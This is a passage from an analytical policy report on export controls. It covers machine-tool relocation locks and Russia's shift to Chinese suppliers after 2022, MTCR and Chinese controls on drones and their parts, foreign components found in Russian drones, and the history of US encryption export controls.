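A licence covers the first export, but a machine tool can last for decades and change hands several times. Some makers have responded by fitting machines with relocation detectors. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, the Japanese manufacturer Mazak fits every new machine with a detector that keeps it from restarting after a move until the owner gets a code from Mazak. Each move requires a new code.

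The procedure in *Export Control*, from the German-Japanese company DMG MORI, also requires an employee to visit the site. The company's export-control staff first register the satellite coordinates of the planned site and the name of the employee who will go there. The employee measures the coordinates again on site and unlocks the machine only if they match the registered ones. If the machine is moved without authorisation, it stays off.

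An owner who bypasses the lock could still have trouble keeping the machine running, because the supplier may refuse to service it. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) tells owners to contact the supplier before they resell or export a machine. Buyers also give assurances to the Japanese trade ministry, and the association warns that anyone who breaks them may lose service on other machines too. DMG MORI says it checks customers again when it provides service and parts.

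Mazak accepted that the detectors might put off some buyers. This risk is smaller for a maker whose rivals use similar locks or cannot match its machines. The number of diversions the locks have prevented is unclear, since neither Mazak nor DMG MORI gives a count in describing its system. A buyer can also look for older machines, which may have no detector. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows a 2001 machine from the Japanese maker Tsugami on sale at a Chinese dealer.

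The locks respond to movement, so they don't disable a machine that stays where its maker installed it. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified nearly 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. Probably over 80 percent arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022. The Russian state later took over DMG MORI's own factory in Ulyanovsk without needing to move the equipment.

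A maker's own employees can also get around its controls. DMG MORI found that former employees of its Russian companies had sold 122 units without management's approval. StateWatch does not report whether locks kept any of the units from working.

A Ukrainian report that StateWatch describes recommends remote control of machine tools, which could let a maker stop a machine even if it has not been relocated. A weapons plant could get around this by keeping its machines offline, unless they were built to stop whenever they fail to receive a regular signal from the maker.

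### Russian imports since 2022

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia imported between 70 and 90 percent of its computer-controlled machine tools, according to StateWatch. The countries imposing sanctions did not focus on machine tools during the first year of the war, as Yurchenko, Hutyk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Third-best option*. By the time these countries tightened restrictions, Russia had largely changed suppliers.

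The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) puts China's share of foreign machine tools in Russia at 20 percent before the invasion, 62 percent at the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector* gives a higher estimate from the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, 80 to 90 percent of imports in 2023 and 2024. Both Ukrainian bodies have an interest in tighter sanctions, and China's share could rise without an increase in its sales if other suppliers left. But both bodies agree that Chinese suppliers replaced most of the others.

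German machines once had 15 to 20 percent of the Russian market. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Talks Self-Reliance* reports that imports of them had nearly disappeared by 2024, and that imports of Japanese and South Korean machines followed a similar trend. Yet The Insider found that shipments to Russia through China by Tsugami, a Japanese brand, rose about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. Both findings could be right, because trade figures may count a Japanese brand's machine as Chinese if it comes from China.

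Chinese makers have replaced Western machines more fully than they have replaced Western controllers. Steblivskyi and Liemienov's *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* describes one route by which the controllers reach Russia. Siemens of Germany or Fanuc of Japan can legally sell a controller to a Chinese company, which builds it into a machine. Promoil, a Russian distributor under US sanctions, then sells the machine under a brand name almost unknown outside Russia. Steblivskyi and Liemienov identified the real makers by comparing models in Promoil's customer videos, where paper covered some of the original logos. Nearly all the machines in Promoil's 2025 catalogue had Fanuc or Siemens controllers.

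This is partly because Russian operators know these controllers and most of the programs for designing parts are made for them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases imports of machine tools*. The Soviet buyers in 1979 similarly asked for Norwegian controllers in Japanese machines. Siemens told Steblivskyi and Liemienov that it had not delivered sanctioned goods to Russia but could not always rule out goods getting there without its knowledge.

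There is little evidence on delay and price. China's share tripled in about ten months, so Russian industry as a whole probably did not wait long for ordinary machines. Promoil's net income rose sixfold in 2023, to 2 billion roubles, which could reflect higher prices, more sales or both.

China, Russia's main supplier, may also be restricting exports of the most precise machine tools, though the evidence is one importer's account. According to Charter97 (2025), the Russian importer told the press in October 2025 that China now required a special licence for machines accurate to 3 or 4 microns, and that even equipment his customers had already bought was difficult to get out of the country. Japan widened its own controls that month to cover general-purpose machine tools, as Hsiao reports in *Japan to expand export controls on dual-use technologies from October 9*.

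Machines also need replacement parts and cutting tools. Russia imported nearly $1.2 billion of consumables for computer-controlled machines between January 2023 and July 2024, or about $63 million a month. European manufacturers made about 16 percent of them, according to UNITED24 Media's *The Billion-Dollar Supply Chain Behind Russia's Weapons-Making Machines*. The European share left sanctioning governments some leverage, but China already supplied more than half of Russia's spare parts. Companies in the Russian air-defence group Almaz-Antey are now developing parts for Western machines and replacements for Siemens controllers.

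Russian production of machine tools is growing from a low base. The arms maker Kalashnikov planned to build 100 in 2022 and 160 in 2023, and expected to double its output in 2024. In May 2026 the former DMG MORI factory exhibited copies of two DMG MORI models with a Russian controller. But the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine reported in 2025 that 98.3 percent of the machine tools in use at Russian companies were foreign.

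Sanctions cut off most of Russia's direct supply of Western machine tools and made it much more dependent on China, but its weapons plants kept getting machines. Checks on buyers could have stopped some of this trade. The Kyiv Post reported that at least 190 of the 210 Russian machine-tool importers analysts examined had worked with defence companies.

### Robots that walk

The EU's robot entry does not mention legs, wheels or a human shape. A walking robot needs a licence only if it meets one of the special-environment tests, falls under another entry (for instance, because of its sensors), or is going to a buyer or use that triggers an end-use control. The American rules on ground vehicles and China's entry on shared control may also apply. Counting axes would not work well for humanoids, because each powered joint is an axis and even a hobbyist's small humanoid can have more than a dozen.

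In an open letter in October 2022, six organisations, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, voluntarily pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software they develop for advanced robotics. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible and to explore technical safeguards.

One of the six was Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Such a pledge can do little to control the use of open code, because anyone can download ROS even if Open Robotics refuses to help with a weapon. A company that sells and services physical robots has more opportunities to check its buyers.

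### What carries over to coordination software

Controls on machine tools have had the most effect where few companies could make the product. Russian factories still rely on Siemens and Fanuc controllers because these are difficult to replace. Coordination software only partly meets this condition. Few companies sell a tested product for mixed fleets of military drones, but the methods behind it are public.

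The machine tools' cost and size also made their export easier to control. A nine-axis machine cost more than $4 million, weighed over 100 tonnes and took foreign engineers months to install. Even after the Soviet Union got four, their capacity limited how many propellers it could make. By contrast, a coordination program costs almost nothing to copy, so a single leak could supply any number of users, though each would still have to do the integration work.

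Dependence on continuing service is the condition that carries over best from machine tools to software. Software can stop working properly when a manufacturer changes a drone's firmware or the user buys a different radio, even though it does not wear out like a cutting tool. A vendor can withhold updates, accounts and engineers, much as DMG MORI can withhold parts. The buyer can respond by keeping an old version on old hardware or hiring someone else to maintain it. Russia's experience with machine tools suggests that this can work for years, though less conveniently. A vendor can also lock its program to particular machines, but running a copy elsewhere does not require moving a 100-tonne object.

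Even under CoCom, the allies did not fully agree on controls. In a 1976 case described by Wrubel, the United States refused an American company a licence to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, then reversed the decision because a French company could supply them. Investigators found that France had exported such machines without asking CoCom. Since 2022, the gap has been much larger because China has not joined the sanctions.

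The American, European and Chinese control lists still differ on which coordination software to control. But China restricts exports of drone software and reportedly of its most precise machine tools, so its officials evidently see some of the same risks. An agreement would be easier to reach on finished military products, which few companies sell, than on planning software that warehouses around the world use.

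## The record of controls on drones

Drones range from aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner to quadcopters that fit in a backpack, and governments have treated the two extremes very differently. Since 1987 a group of states has restricted exports of the largest drones under the same rules as missiles. Controls on small drones and their parts are newer, and China's have the widest effect.

### Half a tonne over 300 kilometres

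The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It also covers drones, because a large uncrewed aircraft can deliver a payload to a distant point much as a cruise missile does. Hayes (2025) explains in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* that the regime is an informal political understanding with no legal force. Members apply it through their own export laws.

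How strictly members should treat a drone depends on its payload and range. If it can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, it falls into Category I, and members should start from a "strong presumption" against exporting it. A drone with the range but not the payload falls into Category II, where each government has much more discretion. Iran's Shahed 136 attack drone is in Category II, although its reported range is 2,000 kilometres.

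The United States has twice changed how it interprets these rules. In July 2020 it began to treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour. The Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk are slower than that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration kept the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* notes.

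In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review requests for certain large drones in the same way as requests for crewed fighters such as the F-16. The change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to China Daily (2025). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that a US official told Reuters the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the step modest and argues for more radical reform, because the presumption of denial remains in the MTCR's guidelines.

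### Did American restraint slow the spread of armed drones?

The official assumes that buyers whom Washington refused went elsewhere. Several counts of the drone trade are relevant to this assumption. DroneXL (2020) summarises research published in *Foreign Affairs*, and the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reports on a study by the RAND Corporation. Good Authority, a political science site, gives a count by scholars. The largest collection, the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington research institute, lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023.

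All of them count sales that took place. To draw a conclusion about restraint, a reader also has to assume something about what would have happened without it, and the assumptions differ:

| Source | Count | Assumption about what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| *Foreign Affairs*, in DroneXL | 11 of the 18 countries tracked bought armed drones from China, 2011–2019 | Without China as a supplier, fewer countries would have armed drones |
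| RAND, in Center for Public Integrity | The US approved sales of 103 large drones, with armed versions for only three countries; China sold to at least nine | Some of China's customers would have bought American or Israeli drones |
| CNAS | 69 armed-drone sales by three suppliers since 2018: 65 percent Turkish, 26 percent Chinese, 8 percent American | With fewer limits, the US would have kept more of the market and more influence |
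| Good Authority | 11 countries have bought armed drones from China since 2010 | The spread may have been inevitable |

The two counts of 11 Chinese customers probably cover mostly the same countries, so they do not confirm each other.

RAND's study has the best evidence that buyers who were refused drones turned to other suppliers. Export rules blocked American and Israeli sales to Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and all three then bought from China. Yet Saudi Arabia still wanted more than 100 Reapers in 2025, which suggests that it did not consider its Chinese drones equivalent. American restraint seems to have kept Saudi Arabia from getting a better aircraft for some years, but not from getting armed drones.

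Turkey's experience gives mixed support to the view that refusing exports creates competitors. Turkey started its own drone industry after failing to import American models, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, and by 2021 it had overtaken China as the largest supplier. But its best-selling armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial would never have applied to an American drone of the same size. CNAS attributes Turkey's success partly to quick delivery and to the TB2's reputation from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. All six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 bought the TB2.

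If the missile rules had been the main obstacle to American drone sales, those sales should have risen after Washington relaxed its interpretation of the rules in 2020. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. The American share of 8 percent comes to about six sales, compared with about 45 for Turkey. This is only a rough test, because many buyers may already have committed to other suppliers by 2020, and three years is a short time for a large arms purchase. Still, CNAS's data show which countries sold drones but not why, so they do not fully support its claim that American adherence to the regime "has given rise to competition."

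A better test would start with a list of refused requests and follow what each buyer did next, because these counts omit any buyers who gave up or waited. Restraint probably worked better when there were fewer suppliers. Israel, which is not a member of the regime, adopted its own presumption of denial for its largest drones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. While the United States and Israel were the only exporters of such aircraft, a buyer refused by both had no other supplier.

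### China's controls on small drones and parts

China has most of the power to withhold small drones from buyers. It supplies about 80 percent of the world's small multirotor drones and their parts, according to *Drones*, a RUSI study of supply chains (Tollast, 2025). China's export controls of September 2023 and their later revisions therefore affect almost everyone who builds small drones, including both sides of the war in Ukraine.

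Prices rose after the controls began. Tollast cites reports that components cost three times as much by early 2024, and CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* reports the same increase for some parts. In June 2025, DroneXL relayed a *Financial Times* finding that prices had doubled. These figures cover different parts and start from different dates, so they are not evidence that prices fell between the reports.

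The controls cannot explain the whole price increase, because demand was also growing fast. Ukraine assembled about 600,000 first-person-view drones (small quadcopters that a pilot flies through video goggles) in 2023 and aimed to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Orders on that scale would raise the price of motors and cameras whatever the export laws were.

Shortages of drone parts were intermittent. *China's Export Restrictions on Drone Parts Could Reshape Global Supply Chains* (McNabb, 2024) reports that in late 2024 Chinese companies cut or stopped sales of batteries, motors and flight controllers to the United States, Europe and Ukraine. The American manufacturer Skydio lost its supply of batteries at about the same time.

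Even so, Ukraine kept buying Chinese parts. A study summarised by FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, found that nearly 97 percent of Ukrainian producers still named China as a primary source. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes a waiver of EU procurement rules that Ukraine needed because it still could not replace critical Chinese components. Tollast found that some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much. The controls made Ukraine's drones more expensive and their supply less reliable, but production still grew.

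### The rules and how China applies them

A rule that applies to every buyer should affect Ukraine and Russia similarly. If China also applies it selectively, its effects on the two countries should diverge after it takes effect. Suppose the price of a motor doubled for Ukrainian buyers and rose by 40 percent for Russian ones. The rule and growing demand could explain the 40 percent increase common to both, but the additional 60 percentage points for Ukrainian buyers would need another explanation, such as selective licensing or Russia's better access to sellers. Nobody seems to have published comparable price series for the two countries, so the real split is unknown.

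Tollast reports that China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million in the first half of 2024, 72 times the value of its direct sales to Ukraine. But the source is a *New York Times* article from September 2023, so the figure probably describes the first half of 2023, before the controls began. If so, the controls cannot have caused the gap.

Direct sales figures also leave out most of Ukraine's purchases. The 72-fold gap implies direct sales to Ukraine of only about $200,000, yet in October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60 percent of the output of DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker. Even if he exaggerated, the great majority of those drones must have come through resellers in other countries.

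Later years offer better evidence of selective treatment. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, a Ukrainian industry figure told German television that China was blocking parts bound for Poland and the Baltic states because it knew they would end up in Ukraine. Analysts who spoke to RFE/RL interpreted the cuts of late 2024 partly as punishment for American restrictions on chip exports. Meanwhile, Chinese companies make flight computers specifically for Russia's main drone factory, at Alabuga, according to *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). Companies that build to the factory's order almost certainly know that it makes weapons.

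Other differences can arise without help from officials. Ukrainian buyers of fibre-optic cable told reporters that Russian customers had outbid them after the seller had accepted the Ukrainians' offer. A Ukrainian drone operator described losing a similar bidding war in late 2022, almost a year before the controls. Hayes reports no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of the resales that investigators traced.

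The export rules probably explain why hobbyists and survey companies with no part in the war paid more around the world, and why component makers with small export volumes struggled to get licences. The blocked shipments to Ukraine's neighbours look more like a political choice. CSIS concludes that China's selective restrictions have directly benefited Russia. They do seem to have helped Russia, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

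### Foreign parts in Russian and Iranian drones

Western governments have had the opposite problem. They want to keep their companies' electronics out of Russian and Iranian weapons, and investigators keep finding them there. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons, supplied the field data for Hayes's report. Ukrainian examinations of newer drones give a later comparison:

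| Drones examined | Foreign or identified parts | Brands' home countries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the Shahed 136 type, 2022–2024 (Hayes) | More than 1,400 identified | All but 15 foreign, from 13 countries |
| One Geran-4, August 2026 (Shumlianskyi) | 98 foreign | 76 American, 10 Chinese, 7 Taiwanese, 5 other |
| One Geran-5, September 2026 (Shumlianskyi) | 115 foreign | 81 American, 11 Chinese, 11 Taiwanese, 12 other |

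The Geran models are Russian versions of the Shahed and successors to it. By August 2026, Ukraine had counted 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapons systems of all kinds, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*.

An "American" part in these counts is one with an American company's mark. Many such companies design their chips but have them made abroad. CAR confirmed with manufacturers that some of the parts were counterfeit, and it found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold directly to the weapons programmes.

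A distributor usually buys a part in an ordinary sale, and the part then changes hands several times. Since 2022, many of the supply chains that CAR traced have started in or passed through mainland China or Hong Kong. One Russian maker of satellite-navigation equipment stopped importing from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China.

Foreign parts reach Russia quickly. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Geran-4 that Ukrainian forces shot down on 12 August 2026. Of its nearly 100 foreign parts, 12 had a readable date of manufacture: seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest was made in March, less than six months before the drone was shot down. The sample is small, but none of the 12 parts came from a stockpile built up before the war.

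Older control lists were unlikely to catch these goods. Very few of the Shahed parts met the MTCR's thresholds, and American rules classed some of the electronics as low-technology consumer goods that companies could export to most countries without a licence. Allied governments responded with the Common High Priority List, 50 customs categories that exporters should watch closely. The list covers more than 90 percent of the parts in CAR's sample, so officials have identified the right goods. But it is a warning list rather than a control list, and companies outside the participating countries make many of the same parts.

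Sanctions changed which parts Russia uses in its missiles and drones. In one Kh-69 cruise missile, 29 percent of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 94 percent of those dated 2024. Drone makers moved towards Chinese suppliers instead. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics identified in the Geran-2, an older model that had relied heavily on Western parts.

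The newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 seem to contradict this trend, since more than 70 percent of their foreign parts are American. Yet Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) cites experts who call the Russian drone programme "critically dependent" on Chinese components. These descriptions can both be true because the flight computers in the new models are Chinese-made boards with American chips, so the country Russia appears to depend on changes with whether an investigator counts chips or assemblies. The assemblies may matter more to a government choosing where to apply pressure, because far fewer companies build a flight computer for Alabuga than resell common chips.

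Sanctions on companies also leave gaps. Most suppliers of parts for the Molniya, a cheaper Russian drone, were not under Western sanctions in September 2026, according to Rushton (2026), in *Majority of companies involved in Russian Molniya drone production unsanctioned, research shows*.

### The American rule of January 2026

The United States made its civilian drones easier to export while it tried to keep chips out of Russian drones. President Trump ordered the change in June 2025 to help American manufacturers, and the Commerce Department's rule in the Federal Register took effect on 20 January 2026.

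Before the rule, companies needed a licence to export listed drones with less than an hour's endurance to any country except Australia, Canada and Britain. The rule removed that requirement for exports to most Wassenaar members, on the grounds of "broad foreign availability".

The licence exception for sending certain cargo drones and crop sprayers to partners and allies loosened missile controls too. Those controls had covered the cargo drones because of their range and the sprayers because their tanks hold more than 20 litres. Exporters who use the exception have to notify the government of their shipments and report on them, so it keeps some information about where the drones go. Drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres do not qualify, which leaves the MTCR's upper limit in place.

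The department gave no count of foreign models or sellers to support its main argument, but China's market share makes the argument easy to believe for complete drones. Ukraine's experience shows that the argument is weaker for components. A country can find another seller of quadcopters far more easily than another source of cheap motors and magnets, so Beijing's controls can do harm that Washington's cannot.

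The practical effect was probably small, since the department expected only about 30 fewer licence applications a year. No published evidence yet shows whether this rule or the August one changed who has drones.

### What controls achieved for different buyers

When controls blocked a purchase, wealthy states mostly got a substitute. The MTCR kept some of them from buying the best American aircraft, probably for years, but no study measures the delay. Under sanctions, Russia has paid more for its electronics but has not waited long for them, according to Shumlianskyi. Researchers whom Hayes cites estimate that Alabuga produced at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024, or about 590 a month. By August 2026, Russia was trying to build 11,000 strike drones in a single month, according to TechRadar's headline. The two figures may not cover the same models, but sanctions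 have clearly not kept production at its earlier level.

Controls have been better at producing information. CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts, and many of the parts had passed through the same few large distributors. In one case, a Japanese component from a Shahed that fell in Ukraine in 2023 was the same model as one found in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that both came from a batch sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. Governments can use such findings to choose whom to sanction or warn. But tracing depends on a physical object with a maker's mark and an invoice at each sale, and a copied coordination program has neither.

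The missile regime has had little effect on armed groups. The Islamic State and the Colombian groups flew small commercial drones that fall far below its thresholds. Iran has supplied larger drones to Hezbollah, the Houthis and other groups, according to CNAS.

Licensing may burden small legitimate buyers the most for their size, because much of the cost of a licence is the same for any order. If the paperwork costs $1,000, it adds $100 per motor for a university laboratory ordering ten, but only ten cents per motor for an arms factory ordering 10,000.

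Controls can also push friendly buyers towards a rival. Ukrainian officials said American export restrictions complicated their purchases of Western drones, which made Chinese ones more important to them. Price also mattered. In 2022 an American Golden Eagle quadcopter cost $14,800, while a DJI model with a thermal camera of the same resolution cost about $5,000.

Hayes proposes relying more on end-use controls, which would apply to any goods, listed or unlisted, when an exporter knows of or has reason to suspect a prohibited use. These controls would suit cheap parts with thousands of ordinary uses. Hayes concedes that they would not reach factories outside the participating countries. A distributor three sales away from the weapon may also have no reason to suspect a prohibited use.

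### Many small drones and one large one

Every threshold in this record applies to one aircraft at a time. That made sense when a bigger load or a longer flight required a bigger aircraft, but a coordinated group can sometimes do the same job with aircraft that each stay under every limit.

Take the rescue service that wants a camera over a flooded river all day. Its drones fly for 25 minutes, spend five of those travelling, and need 50 minutes to recharge. If they take turns, the number of drones required is at least

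$$N \ge \frac{t_{\text{flight}} + t_{\text{charge}}}{t_{\text{on site}}} = \frac{25 + 50}{20} = 3.75$$

so four drones can keep one camera over the river for as long as the power lasts. None of them reaches even the old 30-minute limit, yet together they stay on site longer than a single drone with three hours' endurance. The software that schedules the handovers provides the extra endurance, and no drone's data sheet lists it.

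Several coordinated drones can also replace one with a larger payload if the load is divisible. Ten cargo drones that each carry 50 kilograms, a tenth of the Category I payload, can together deliver half a tonne of blankets but not a half-tonne generator. Coordination also cannot get a drone with a 20-kilometre range to a town 300 kilometres away unless someone sets up charging stations along the route. The old thresholds therefore still suit heavy single loads and long distances, which the missile regime's founders had in mind.

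A rule that added up the payload or flight time of a whole fleet would close the gap in theory, but companies sell drones a few at a time, and a buyer can add more later or connect machines from different makers. The rule would also cover many farms. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide, and a contractor with a dozen of them could easily exceed a limit meant for one large aircraft.

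The equipment that lets drones work together is light and ordinary. Both of Russia's newest Geran models have a Chinese mesh modem. The modem also carries video and a pilot's commands, so finding one in the wreckage does not prove that the drones coordinated. The software that would show whether they did adds nothing to a drone's payload, range or endurance.

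## The record of controls on cryptography and hacking software

Coordination code can cross a border as a file, unlike machine tools and drones, which have to be shipped. Governments have tried to control two other kinds of software that can be sent the same way. The United States restricted encryption for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and since 2013 the Wassenaar states have restricted some tools for breaking into computers.

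### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War almost all the buyers were armed forces and governments, so the United States classed every encryption product as a munition. It still did so when banks and software companies came to need encryption too. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that by then nobody could tell a civilian system from a military one by its strength, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

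Because cryptographic products were classed as munitions, a company needed the State Department's approval to export them, which could take weeks or months. It also had to name the final customer, which a company selling through dealers often could not do. The department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. Officials made exceptions for banking products and for products that only checked identities or detected tampering.

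*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent review by the National Research Council that Congress had requested, identified two purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent. The other was to let the government see what companies were developing and have some influence over it.

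In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reached a compromise with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security. It let companies export products with little delay if the products used either of two approved algorithms with keys no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council looked for a technical reason for the 40-bit limit and found none, and the limit was probably a political bargain.

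### What sixteen bits are worth

The simplest way to break a good cipher is to try every key. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys, so the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own standard for sensitive unclassified data, have

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

times as many possibilities as 40-bit keys. Public demonstrations soon showed how little protection either length gave:

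| Year | Key length | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
| 1998 | 56 bits | A purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

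The MIT computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed about 15 days to try every 40-bit key and some 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built its DES-cracking machine in less than a year. It tested more than 88 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine and a half days. The 56-hour result was somewhat lucky, because the machine found the key after about a quarter of the search. The 1999 record, which EFF (1999) announced jointly with the volunteer network Distributed.Net, relied on ordinary computers for much of the work.

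Forty-bit encryption still hindered the NSA. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. The agency could reasonably spend a month of computing on one message it knew was interesting, but not on each of millions of messages to find the interesting ones. The limit gave customers too little protection against a thief willing to spend time on decryption, while still making interception harder than the agency wanted.

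### PGP, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an e-mail encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, maintaining only that it could control the same text in electronic form.

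Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that position in court. He argued that requiring him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle, violated his First Amendment right to free speech. The district court agreed in 1996, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in May 1999. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the appeals court treated source code as protected speech but stressed that not all software is expression.

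The appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then changed the regulations, and the court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The case ended in 2003 without a Supreme Court ruling.

Peter Junger brought a similar challenge in the Sixth Circuit. The district court found source code too functional to deserve First Amendment protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court reversed that finding and held that the First Amendment does protect source code, but it left open whether national security could still justify the restrictions. *Bernstein* and *Junger* made export control of code legally risky, but they didn't end it, as is often claimed. The government retreated before a higher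 court could settle whether the controls were constitutional.

### From the State Department to open release

In December 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they committed to developing "recoverable" encryption, which lets an authorised third party obtain the keys. An earlier government standard meant to guarantee access, the 80-bit Clipper, had attracted few users.

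The bargain lasted barely two years. By September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke 56-bit encryption, the administration had relaxed the rules on 56-bit products without requiring the commitment. Customers by then wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost about the same to provide. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the next step, a policy announced in September 1999 that allowed exports of any key length, after a technical review, to most users outside countries listed as sponsors of terrorism. The rule appeared in the Federal Register (2000) on 14 January and made special provision for open-source code. That July the United States dropped licence requirements for exports to the European Union and several other partners, after European governments had freed trade in these products among themselves.

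Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the collapse. The internet created a mass market for encryption, open-source projects had no single manufacturer to regulate, and the government itself wanted to buy secure commercial products. A bill with similar effects had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The 2000 rules were only a partial liberalisation. They freed retail products and sales to most private customers but kept controls on equipment for protecting large communications networks and on many sales to foreign governments. The government gave up the controls that hurt business most and mattered least to intelligence, because the NSA's main targets were national networks.

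### The case for the controls

The controls slowed the use of encryption. The National Research Council accepted this even though it recommended loosening the controls. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no such foreign product. When American products left encryption out or shipped with a weak version, most of the world's users went without strong encryption.

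Critics replied with a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But many were separate programs that people had to find, install and remember to use. The surveyors had copies of fewer than a tenth of the products they had brochures for, and several foreign manuals allowed dangerously short passwords. American products were not clearly better. One reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular programs.

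It is hard to tell how much of the delay the law caused. Few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them, so indifference must explain part of the delay. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, but for most of those forty years hardly any civilians wanted encryption. The policy faced a demanding test only in the 1990s, and it failed. There is no public figure for how much intelligence the delay preserved. Major powers used their own ciphers, which were practically unbreakable, so whatever intelligence the NSA kept came mainly from less careful targets.

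Export controls also weakened security for American users. Netscape offered a boxed version of its browser with strong encryption and a downloadable version with weak encryption, and far more Americans used the weak one because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption by default. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users' identities, avoided trouble by removing all its cryptographic code, including the code that verified identities. In another case, Chinese nationals broke into a multinational's customer support offices in China and apparently copied its files. Export rules had made it hard to install file encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

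### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The designers of the web's encryption protocol included weak "export-grade" options to comply with the export rules. Many servers still supported these options 15 years after the rules changed, and in March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited them.

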